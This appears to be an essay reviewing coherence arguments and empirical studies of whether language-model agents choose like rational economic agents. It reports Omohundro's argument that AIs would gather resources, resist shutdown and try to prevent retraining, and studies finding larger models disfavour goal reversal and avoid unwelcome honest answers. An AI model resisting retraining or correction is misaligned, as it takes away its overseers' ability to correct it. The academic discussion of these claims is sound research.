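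Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns how to describe an agent that already meets their conditions. The Dutch book results constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem does connect wasteful choices with failing to maximise expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Thornley also found that Omohundro had overlooked completeness by assuming that preferences without loops must put every option in a single order.

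Thornley's example of incomplete preferences is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Many people would not prefer either one. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, but the extra dollar probably makes no difference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No set of utilities can represent it, because if the egg and the album had the same utility, the egg with a dollar would have more, and the person would have to prefer it.

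A dealer can try to exploit such a gap. Suppose an AI agent has the egg and $100, and the dealer offers the album in exchange for both. The agent does not prefer either side of the deal, so it may accept. The dealer then offers the egg and $99 for the album. The agent again has no preference, but if it accepts, it ends up with the egg and a dollar less than it started with.

Thornley's solution is a rule against choosing any option worse than one the agent has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg and $100 therefore refuses the egg and $99 and keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg and $99 to the album. Thornley shows that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can plan ahead.

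The agent loses nothing, but its choices will puzzle an economist who treats it as a black box. Suppose two copies of it each own the album, and the dealer offers each the egg and $99 in exchange. The copy that received the album as a gift may accept, while the copy that gave up the egg and $100 for the album refuses. *Homo economicus* would make the same choice in both cases, since the options are the same. To predict what Thornley's agent will do, the economist has to know what it has turned down before.

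Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" strangely. He proved a small theorem showing that if an agent can say how much it would pay to move from any situation to any other, and nobody can pump money out of it, then its preferences contain no loops. He also pointed out that an agent that can put a price on every move already has complete preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that an agent can have preferences without loops and still not maximise expected utility.

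Thornley and Shah eventually agreed on the mathematics, but Thornley thought earlier writers had made an error, while Shah thought they had only left an assumption unstated. Shah also held that coherence arguments alone cannot show that an AI will have goals, though he found other arguments for this plausible. Thornley was right to insist on making the assumption explicit, because the rest of the argument depends on it. His rule shows that a capable agent could have gaps in its preferences and still avoid the money pump, but it is no evidence that training will produce such agents.

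### Whether it is worth being unexploitable

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that advanced AIs would meet all four conditions, even if violating them left an agent open to exploitation. He also denies that every violation does so. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and the same penny to avoid a risk of one in a billion. That is odd, but nobody can exploit it to guarantee that the agent loses. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness works if the aim is only to predict how an AI will behave.

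Bales points out that successful organisations can be exploitable. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board and rank three plans. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each member's preferences are consistent, but by majority vote the board's preferences form a loop: it prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many boards still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition between companies, presumably because such loops rarely do them much harm. A team of AI agents that voted on its decisions could have the same kind of loops.

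Someone who wants an AI's money has easier ways to get it than a money pump, such as feeding it false information or using better knowledge of the stock market. Engineers might therefore do better to teach the AI finance than to check whether its preferences are circular. Maximising expected utility exactly may also be impossible when there are very many possible outcomes.

Bales also argues that when an AI with circular preferences builds a successor without them, the change has a drawback by the AI's own standards that Omohundro did not mention. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To remove the loop, it has to drop one of its own preferences, so it might build a successor that prefers A to C instead. The successor will then pay to swap C for A, which the original AI considers a change for the worse.

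However, Omohundro had allowed for costs in general, and some of these costs would fall as engineers put more effort into AI. The benefits may also be larger for AIs than for boards, since an adversary with access to an AI's code could search it for loops. Bales accepts a weaker conclusion, that the threat of exploitation will push AIs closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet or that others are likely to exploit. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had also described the arguments as a force acting on AIs. This weaker conclusion is much easier to defend, and economists can accept it because they already treat consistency as an approximation when they study people.

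Bales's last objection is that expected utility by itself predicts nothing, because an observer who can choose the utilities freely can explain any behaviour. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent seems to have fallen for the money pump, but it may have wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, and thought this worth three cents.

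The explanation fails if the agent cares only about what it has when the day ends. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) similarly restricts the agent's values to the final state of a world without chance. An economist can therefore make predictions, but only by assuming something about what the agent wants, which is harder to do for an opaque AI than for a person.

### Which traders survive in a market

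Competition might remove irrational agents even if no agent repairs itself. Friedman relied on this idea when he argued that firms behave as if they maximised their returns. Three years earlier, *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) had argued more cautiously that a firm survives by making some profit, not the largest possible. Alchian wrote that "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," because a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors.

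Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be driving after a few hours. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic will change even if every traveller takes the same route as before. The example supports Hanson's case because the economist needs no theory of how travellers think. But it doesn't show that the travellers who keep going are rational, since they chose the road with petrol by luck.

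Even a firm that has lasted a century may owe its survival to luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) notes that mainstream economists nevertheless treat Alchian's article as a defence of profit maximisation, while evolutionary economists claim it as support for their own approach.

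Alchian's argument requires competitors to behave differently from one another. If most firms rent copies of the same AI model, those copies will tend to make the same mistakes, and competition will have few better agents to select.

In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) worked out which investors survive when prices depend on the investors' own behavior. They start with complete markets, in which people can buy and sell a claim on every possible future event. If all the traders are equally patient, those with accurate beliefs eventually take all the wealth from those without. This holds however cautious the traders are, as long as none of them will risk everything.

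A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time can show how this works. Two investors start with equal wealth. One knows the odds, and the other thinks the coin is fair. Before each toss, they divide their money between claims on heads and claims on tails according to the chances they believe in. Each head raises the informed investor's wealth by 20 per cent relative to the other's, since 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail lowers it by 20 per cent, since 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the informed investor is

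1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5

times as rich as the other, and owns 88 per cent of the total.

The result is different if the informed investor is less patient, spending 5 per cent of their wealth before each toss while the other investor spends 2 per cent. After the same hundred tosses, the ratio is 7.5 × (0.95/0.98)¹⁰⁰, or about one-third. The investor with the wrong beliefs now owns three-quarters of the wealth and will go on gaining. The informed investor is not irrational, since economists do not count impatience as a mistake.

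Hanson's simplest agents would do even worse because they are risk-neutral. If someone takes bets on this coin at even odds, such an agent stakes everything on heads every time. After ten tosses its average wealth is 6.2 times what it started with, but it has a 99.4 per cent chance of being broke. A bettor who follows John Kelly's formula stakes only a fifth of their money each time, so they never lose everything, and they are 22 per cent richer after six heads and four tails.

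Irrational traders can also persist in incomplete markets, where people cannot trade claims on some events. Blume and Easley's survey *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) describes optimists who bid up the price of an asset until rational traders prefer to sell and spend the money now. Selling is the rational traders' best choice, but they save less, and the optimists may end up with all the wealth. Overconfident traders can also come to dominate a market where outside forces set the prices, because rational traders cannot profit by betting against them.

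Owners who want the highest expected dividends take money out of a firm once its reserves reach a certain level, and sooner or later a run of losses will use up the rest. A firm that kept more in reserve would be less profitable for its owners but more likely to survive. Efficient firms can also lose to inefficient ones, because prices change as firms grow and shrink, and a method that was profitable at the old prices may not be at the new ones.

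Markets reward accurate beliefs, saving and not betting everything, but an agent can be perfectly consistent without any of these. An AI agent that trades for a company may have very accurate beliefs, but the company decides how much of the profit to withdraw. The AI's trading fund may therefore shrink because the company is impatient, rather than because of any flaw in the AI.

### Consistency, self-interest and stable goals

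In 2008, Hanson listed selfish and stable desires among the standard assumptions. The money pump argument supports only consistent choice, but people who say that AI will resemble *homo economicus* often conflate consistency with having such desires.

Suppose a company trains an AI to book travel for its customers. It ranks flights by each customer's budget and dislike of early mornings, correctly estimates the chance of a missed connection, and never pays for a series of changes that leaves it with the booking it started with. It chooses as consistently as any agent in a textbook, but it wants nothing for itself. An economist could model its purchases using the customer's preferences, but would be wrong to expect it to bargain over its pay. Omohundro allowed for such agents. In his account, an altruistic AI would work for world peace as efficiently as a greedy one would pursue money.

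He did argue that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and protect itself. An AI whose goal is to win chess games can't win any if someone switches it off, and can win more with extra computers, so it would behave selfishly without having a selfish goal. The strength of these reasons depends on the goal. An AI meant to win as many games as possible, forever, always has a use for another computer, while one meant only to book a flight by tonight has little use for a computer that arrives tomorrow.

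AIs could also become self-interested through selection. But in Ely and Szentes's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the mutant machines that take over need not be more consistent than the machines they displace.

Omohundro thought that AIs would also keep their goals stable. An AI that loves books would not let anyone turn it into one that burns them, since by its present standards that would be a disaster. But he allowed three exceptions. The most important, which he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, involves threats. Suppose that a rival can steal $100 from an AI that cares only about its wealth, and that retaliating would cost the AI another $50 and the rival $200. The rival steals the money because it knows the AI would not retaliate. If the AI changes itself so that revenge is worth more than $50 to it, and lets the rival inspect the change, the rival will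 leave the money alone and the AI will never have to take revenge.

James Miller, the economist Yudkowsky had suggested as a referee, later extended this idea. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an AI might rewrite its goals to cooperate, make promises or resist blackmail more effectively. AIs in very competitive environments might even end up with nearly identical goals. If so, a perfectly consistent AI could have unstable goals because changing them is advantageous, and an economist could no longer take its preferences as given.

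Owners can change an AI's goals too. Suppose a purchasing agent pays $1 on Friday to swap supplier A for supplier B. Its owner retrains it over the weekend, and on Monday it pays $1 to swap back. Each version's preferences are consistent, but the owner has paid $2 and still has supplier A. An agent of the kind Omohundro described would have tried to prevent the retraining. The travel agent would have no reason to resist retraining if it cared only about its current customer's trip and not about how later versions of itself will choose.

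## How AI systems behave when tested as economic agents

Arguments about money pumps and market selection give reasons to expect AI systems to choose consistently. Since 2023, economists and computer scientists have measured how consistently language models choose by giving them the tests they already gave to people, and sometimes to monkeys, rats and pigeons. The tester usually records only what the subject chooses, so the tests work even on an opaque system.

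### Two shopping trips that no ranking can explain

Suppose an AI agent has $10 a day to spend on coffee and tea for an office. On Monday a packet of coffee costs $1 and a packet of tea $2, and the agent buys two of coffee and four of tea. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys four of coffee and two of tea. It spends the full $10 each day, although the other day's basket would have cost only $8. The agent therefore chose each basket over the other when the other was cheaper, and no stable ranking of baskets can explain both choices.

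An agent that bought six packets of the cheaper drink and two of the more expensive one each day would pass, because neither basket would have been affordable on the other day. An agent that bought only tea would also pass, since the test allows any tastes. Economists call the rule the generalised axiom of revealed preference. If a chain of choices shows that one basket is at least as good as another, the agent must never pick the second when the first would have cost less. In 1967 Afriat proved that choices obey this rule exactly when some well-behaved utility function can explain them. He later devised a score for how closely choices follow the rule, where 1 means no contradictions. The office agent scores 0.8, because it could have bought the basket it rejected for 80 per cent of what it spent.

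In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this test to GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT. In each run, the model made 25 choices, dividing 100 points between two goods at randomly chosen prices. The researchers did 100 runs in each of four settings and recruited 347 Americans to do the same tasks. The table gives the average scores.

| Choice between | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, list of 11 options |
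|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today and in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

Subjects were unlikely to pass the test by chance, since 99.9 per cent of simulated subjects who chose at random contradicted themselves. But GPT-3.5 did well only with one way of presenting the choice. Rewording the prices from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit" left every budget unchanged, yet it lowered people's scores a little and GPT-3.5's much more. With the original wording, GPT-3.5 almost always bought less of whatever became more expensive. With the new wording, it barely responded to the prices of assets, and when it divided money with a stranger, it tended to buy more for whichever person's share was more expensive.

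Chen and colleagues suspect that the model defaulted to phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split". That can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that always split its points evenly would pass the test perfectly.

Because the test used only two goods, any contradiction would show up between some pair of baskets. The test therefore could not catch a loop like Ann's, in which each pair of choices is consistent but all three together are not. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests that the rule may be harder to satisfy with more goods and budgets, which researchers can easily give to a language model but not to a person.

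### Knowing economics and choosing consistently

Another kind of test measures whether a model can work out what a rational agent should do. In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) divided rational decision-making into many small elements and graded 14 models on them. According to Hadfield and Koh, the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33 per cent better than guessing in strategic settings. In a 2025 follow-up, almost every model did barely better than guessing on profit maximisation. These results are now of historical interest because the models tested are several generations old.

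A high grade on a test of economic reasoning would not show that a model chooses consistently. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out that when aims conflict, as return and safety do in an investment, no answer is correct in the abstract. A model can therefore reason well and still have no stable preference. Conversely, a shopper who has never heard of marginal cost can choose consistently between coffee and tea for years.

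### Why one study found stable preferences and another did not

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked most questions ten times, in both orders, and fitted a utility to each outcome so that

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

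Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ measures how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If one outcome's average utility is one unit higher than the other's and the two variances add up to one, the model should pick that outcome 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this equation better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of random triples of outcomes formed a loop, compared with the 25 per cent expected from coin tosses. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility.

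Training may help explain why preference loops are so rare. Developers commonly adjust a model using scores for its answers, which they derive from human raters' comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the standard method assumes those comparisons follow a single consistent scale. Scores on one scale cannot form a loop, even if the raters' opinions did. Some newer training methods relax this assumption, but the survey found no study that had run revealed-preference tests on models trained with them.

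Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about stability. They gave five leading models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the possible answers, or asked for a number instead of words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. When the models rated job applicants' cover letters, asking them for reasons first changed some ratings considerably.

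Both studies could be right about the same model. Suppose a model always picks tea over coffee when tea comes first, but only 40 per cent of the time when tea comes second. Mazeika and colleagues would average the two orders and record a 70 per cent preference for tea. Khan and colleagues would record a shift of 60 percentage points caused by the order alone.

Mazeika and colleagues average each model's choices over both orders of the options. They argue that a model that always answers "A" is indifferent, and has no other way to show it when the question forces a choice. Their utilities did predict choices better after averaging. GPT-4o also ranked outcomes in much the same way when they translated the questions, added typing errors or relabelled the options. This is good evidence that the models have a ranking. But a purchasing agent usually sees a list of products once, in an order the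 seller may have chosen, so the order may still affect what it buys.

The two studies conflict most directly over human lives. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They had not asked for this ratio. They fitted a curve to the model's choices for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, their exchange rate is e raised to the power (b₂ − b₁)/a. When a is small, so that utility hardly depends on the number of lives, a slight preference between countries turns into a huge ratio. With a made-up a of 0.2 and a gap in b of 0.46, the ratio is ten to one. By the equation for choices, with variances adding up to one, the same gap means only that the model picks one country over the other 68 per cent of the time when the numbers are equal.

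Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a scale. The model favoured some countries over others when the scale had no neutral point, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when the scale included one.

The neutral answer isn't conclusive, because developers train models to say that all lives count equally, and an agent that must allocate something scarce can't always stay neutral. It might also reflect one of Thornley's preferential gaps rather than indifference. Adding a life to one side, like the dollar added to the Fabergé egg, would help distinguish the two. But the tenfold ratio is much less certain than the finding that large models rarely choose in loops.

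### Models that must do what they choose

The models in Mazeika's study only stated preferences and did not have to act on them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models from ten developers carry out whatever they chose. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, each model chose between two questions and answered one. In another, it chose between two pieces of professional work and began the one it chose. To save money, the researchers cut the work off after a few hundred words, but the models had no information about this limit beforehand.

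More capable models again produced fewer loops when choosing questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of this correlation reflects a habit in several models of strongly favouring the option in one position, which made their choices look random because the researchers shuffled the options. Without the six models that had the strongest habit, the correlation was −0.60. For the professional tasks, the correlation among the 13 models without a strong habit was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to include all the models, on the grounds that a loop counts whatever its cause. But the cause matters to an owner, who can correct for a position habit by asking each question twice with the options in a different order.

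The models also chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. Most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks of the same length. This tendency was stronger in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine that always reason before answering.

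Hadfield and Koh had suggested that designers could build agents that, unlike people, do not shirk. These models behaved as though tedious work were something to avoid, although developers had no obvious reason to train them that way. However, choosing the shorter of two jobs on offer is different from neglecting a job already assigned.

### Investments, risk and the order of the options

Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between investments and answer with a single letter. Each investment had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the result may vary. Every model reliably chose the investment with the higher return when it also had the lower risk. The table gives the other results for six of the models. The first three columns are scores, where 1 is perfect, and the last is an estimate of risk aversion.

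| Model | Avoids loops | Treats identical options alike | Ignores a worse third option | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.009 |

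When both options were the same investment, most models nearly always chose the same letter. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because the investor gets the same thing either way. But if two firms offer identical funds, this preference harms the firm in the less favoured position, which loses business to the other.

Adding a plainly worse third investment changed the models' odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, though it should not have. Their order of preference mostly stayed the same.

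Llama 3.1, the least capable model in Wang's experiments, has the best scores in the two middle columns, probably because its preferences are so weak. A model that chooses almost at random will treat identical options alike. Buchanan and Foster estimate that when one investment is two points better by a model's own standards, Gemma 4 picks it 95 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 only 52 per cent.

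All 12 models avoided risk, but to very different degrees. Buchanan and Foster describe each model's choices by

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the risk aversion in the table. Suppose a customer can have a return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, or 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. GPT-4o values these at about 4.1 and 3, and takes the safe one. Its smaller sibling GPT-4o mini, with a β of 0.004, values them at 4.5 and 6, and takes the risky one. A customer who gave no instructions about risk would get a different portfolio depending on which model happened to answer. The models gave their answers without reasoning first, so an agent that deliberates might choose differently.

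These estimates take the model's beliefs as given because the prompt specifies the return and the risk. In most real decisions an agent has to form its own beliefs, and an observer who doesn't know those beliefs could badly misread its preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) therefore asks models for their beliefs separately, then estimates their utilities from their choices. This lets a tester tell whether a bad decision came from a factual mistake or an unwanted preference. The models in that study fell short of maximising expected utility, even given their own stated beliefs.

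### Human biases and homo silicus

Psychologists have many questions that lead people to make inconsistent choices. In one, people receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of another $1,000. Most take the $500. In a companion question, they receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Most take the gamble. In both questions, the safe choice leaves them with $1,500, and the gamble leaves them with either $1,000 or $2,000.

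In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models from four families, all released by 2024, questions like these. On six questions about preferences, more capable models made more of the mistakes people make. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On ten questions about beliefs, such as how to use new evidence, more capable models were more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Bini and colleagues guess that the models learned human preferences from human raters, while more data and computing power made them better at statistics.

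This is compatible with what Mazeika found. A fitted utility model scores each description separately, so it can value a sure gain differently from the equivalent sure loss without creating a loop in the agent's preferences. An agent could therefore rank descriptions consistently and still be easy to manipulate by rewording its options.

Whether human mistakes are a fault in a model depends on what the model is for. The economist John Horton proposed using language models as simulated people in economic experiments, and called the simulated subject *homo silicus*. A firm that wants to predict how shoppers will react to a price rise needs a simulation that makes the same mistakes they do, but a shopper who lets an AI agent buy things with her credit card wants it to avoid mistakes.

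Some experiments mix the two purposes. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as "a human decision maker", so their results may partly reflect the model's predictions of how people choose.

Models have had uneven success at imitating people. Khan and colleagues asked five models to answer survey questions as people from 15 countries would. On average, the models' answers were about six times as far from real people's answers as people in different countries were from one another. A prompt tuned on real answers reduced this to about twice, so people in another country would still have been a better guide to a country's views. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 chose in much the same way whether they described it as young or elderly, or as having a college or only an elementary education, whereas the consistency of real people's choices varies between such groups.

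Assigning roles to models also affects how they behave as agents. *Revealed Rationality* cites an experiment by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist" made models' purchases substantially less consistent. Bini and colleagues modestly reduced models' biases by telling them to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility, but adding further useful information to the instruction did not help. Nobody has yet found a role that reliably makes a model consistent.

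### Shopping and bargaining

*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews research on agents that shop for people. Language models react more strongly than people to nudges, which are changes in presentation that steer a choice without changing the options. In experiments about trading comfort for money, such as waiting longer for a discount, larger and newer models had sharper and steadier preferences than small, old ones. The models may therefore be better at ranking products than at ignoring how a shop displays them.

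Some auctions allow an exact test of strategic choice because economists know the best strategy. In one type, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a machine is worth $100 to an agent. If the agent bids $95 and the best rival bids $90, it wins and pays $90, just as it would by bidding $100. If the rival bids $97, the agent misses the chance to buy the machine for $3 less than it is worth. Bidding above $100 risks paying too much, so the agent can never do better than to bid the true value.

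Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 such auctions with each of two models. The first model bid its exact value every time, while the second did so only once, though its bids were usually close. The item still went to the bidder who valued it most in every auction. When the models bargained in free conversation, the first reached a deal about 97 per cent of the time and the second about 93 per cent. Both always reached a deal when offers had a fixed format.

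An AI agent is also more than its model. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studies 91 bargaining agents that student teams built for a competition. All ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or its lighter version, but the students gave them different prompts, control programs and fixed rules.

The researchers tried to predict each agent's next move from a few of its earlier games, without seeing its prompt or code. They trained a statistical model on games between 13 other AI systems, then showed it as many as 16 games played by the agent in question. It predicted better than a large language model that read the earlier games and guessed. This supports Hanson's view that an observer can learn a lot from choices alone. But the agents played the same kinds of game throughout, so this version of Hausman's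 road test covered only familiar conditions.

### Errors in longer tasks

An agent that runs a business for a month will make many decisions, and it matters whether its mistakes all point the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, split models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a machine is worth $100. An agent that always values it at $110 has a squared error of 100, all from bias. An agent that values it at $90 half the time and $110 the other half has the same squared error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the first agent scores 0 and the second scores 1.

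Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each. Errors became less systematic as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more systematic on easy questions and less systematic on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

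Two critics thought this went too far. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that incoherence measures only variance's share of the error, so a model that is almost always right can still score as highly incoherent. For example, if bias² falls from 50 to 1 while variance falls from 50 to 9, incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9 although the systematic error has almost vanished. The second critique, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments don't settle whether the conclusion is true.

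Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the questions models reason about for longer also tend to be harder. They therefore compared long and short answers to the same question, and the long ones were still less consistent. But a model may reason for longer because it is already uncertain. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made their errors more systematic, which suggests that longer reasoning mostly reflects uncertainty rather than causing inconsistency.

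The distinction between variance and bias is useful to economists whatever it implies about goals, because the independent mistakes of many shopping agents cancel out but a shared bias does not. An owner can also reduce variance, though not bias, by running an agent several times before acting. If the agent is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority of nine independent runs is right 90 per cent of the time.

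### Self-interest, stability and the next generation

The evidence that AI systems are self-interested is weak. When dividing money with a stranger in Chen and colleagues' study, people gave their own payment a weight of about 0.74 and GPT-3.5 gave its own a weight of 0.51, where 0.5 means treating both payments equally. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, but they calculated this with the same exchange rates that made the ratios between countries fragile.

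Wang and colleagues found preferences that seem to serve neither users nor developers. When models could write about anything, most of their essays were contemplative pieces on subjects such as memory or silence. A language model then wrote questions that would prompt similar essays, and nearly every model preferred these to questions from real people. Style may partly explain this, since the models also liked well-written questions and only this category was machine-written. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. All else equal, they would choose a question without this drawback over one with it about 86 per cent of the time.

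These experiments measured preferences about work. They cannot show whether AI agents would want wealth, because no model could keep anything it earned. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve models' work by using the models' own preferences as incentives, which had no reliable effect. If that result holds more widely, the bonuses and share contracts of principal-agent theory would do little to improve these systems' work.

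The evidence that models' choices are consistent is stronger than the evidence that they are stable. Models rarely prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but wording, order and roles can all change what they choose. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later also followed a pattern, common in people, that leads to changes of mind as the payments get closer. Suppose an agent values a payment n months away at its amount divided by 1 + 0.25n. It values $1,100 next month at $880, so it prefers $1,000 today. If both payments are a year further off, it values the $1,100 at about $259 and the $1,000 at $250, so it prefers to wait for the larger one. Once the year has passed, it will prefer the $1,000 again.

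Larger models in Mazeika's study gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, much as Omohundro predicted. These were only stated preferences, and an owner can still retrain a model that states them. Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, one close to zero, and its choices then closely matched these targets.

General trends have held across model generations better than specific measurements have. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Wang and colleagues found the same with newer models, different questions and real tasks. The tendency to favour an option because of its position has also persisted, from GPT-4o to Claude 4.6 Sonnet. But a model's exact attitude to risk is a poor predictor of that of even the most closely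 related models, and the newest models in any of these studies, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already have successors. Reusens and colleagues cite shopping experiments in which just updating the model behind the agents substantially shifted products' market shares.

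## When market outcomes depend on what the agents are like

Economists could ignore the quirks of individual AI agents if a market reached much the same prices and trades no matter who was trading. Hanson's black boxes would then be safe to use even if nobody understood what was inside them. Two well-known results suggest that some markets work this way.

### Shoppers who spend at random

The law of demand holds that people buy less of a good when its price rises. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker argued that this law does not require rational buyers. He imagined consumers who spend their whole income at random, with every affordable combination of goods equally likely. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* traces how economists have used this model since, including in six experiments.

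Suppose a shopper divides $100 at random between bread, at $1 a loaf, and everything else. The shopper buys anywhere from 0 to 100 loaves, and 50 on average. If the price rises to $2, the shopper can afford at most 50 loaves and buys 25 on average, half as many as before, without ever having weighed bread against anything else. Random choosers are about as far from *homo economicus* as buyers can be, and they almost always fail the consistency test that Chen and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5.

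Peck (2006) shows that average purchases fall with price no matter how likely the shopper is to choose each combination. Becker considered a second kind of irrationality, which Peck (2004) calls inertia, where people try to keep buying what they bought before. Someone who used to buy 60 loaves and spend the other $40 on milk would need $160 to do the same after the price rise, and so has to buy less of something.

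Becker's argument works because a higher price shrinks the set of things people can afford, however they choose among them. But his shoppers take the price as given. According to Langlois (2009), *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, the economist Israel Kirzner objected that this assumption leaves some rationality in the model. The assumption also doesn't explain how traders who choose at random could arrive at a price.

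### Traders who bid at random

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) studied the continuous double auction, in which buyers can post bids and sellers can post asking prices at any time, and a trade takes place as soon as the two meet. According to Ladley, they compared markets of 12 graduate business students with markets of 12 zero-intelligence programs. The programs picked prices at random, except that a buyer never bid more than the good was worth to it and a seller never asked less than the good had cost.

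Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as traders' gains as a share of the maximum possible. With the limit in place, the random programs came close to 100 per cent. Gode and Sunder concluded that the auction's efficiency comes mostly from its structure and does not depend on the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

A market of four traders shows why random bids can do so well. One buyer values a sack of grain at $100 and another at $60, while one seller can supply a sack for $40 and another for $80. The total gain is largest, at $60, if the $100 buyer buys from the $40 seller and the others don't trade. The $100 buyer can make high bids that the other buyer can't, and the $40 seller can ask low prices that the other seller can't, so these two are most likely to trade first. If they trade with the other two instead, the total gain is $20 + $20 = $40, or 67 per cent of the maximum. Without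 the limit that stops traders from trading at a loss, the $60 buyer might buy from the $80 seller, for a combined loss of $20.

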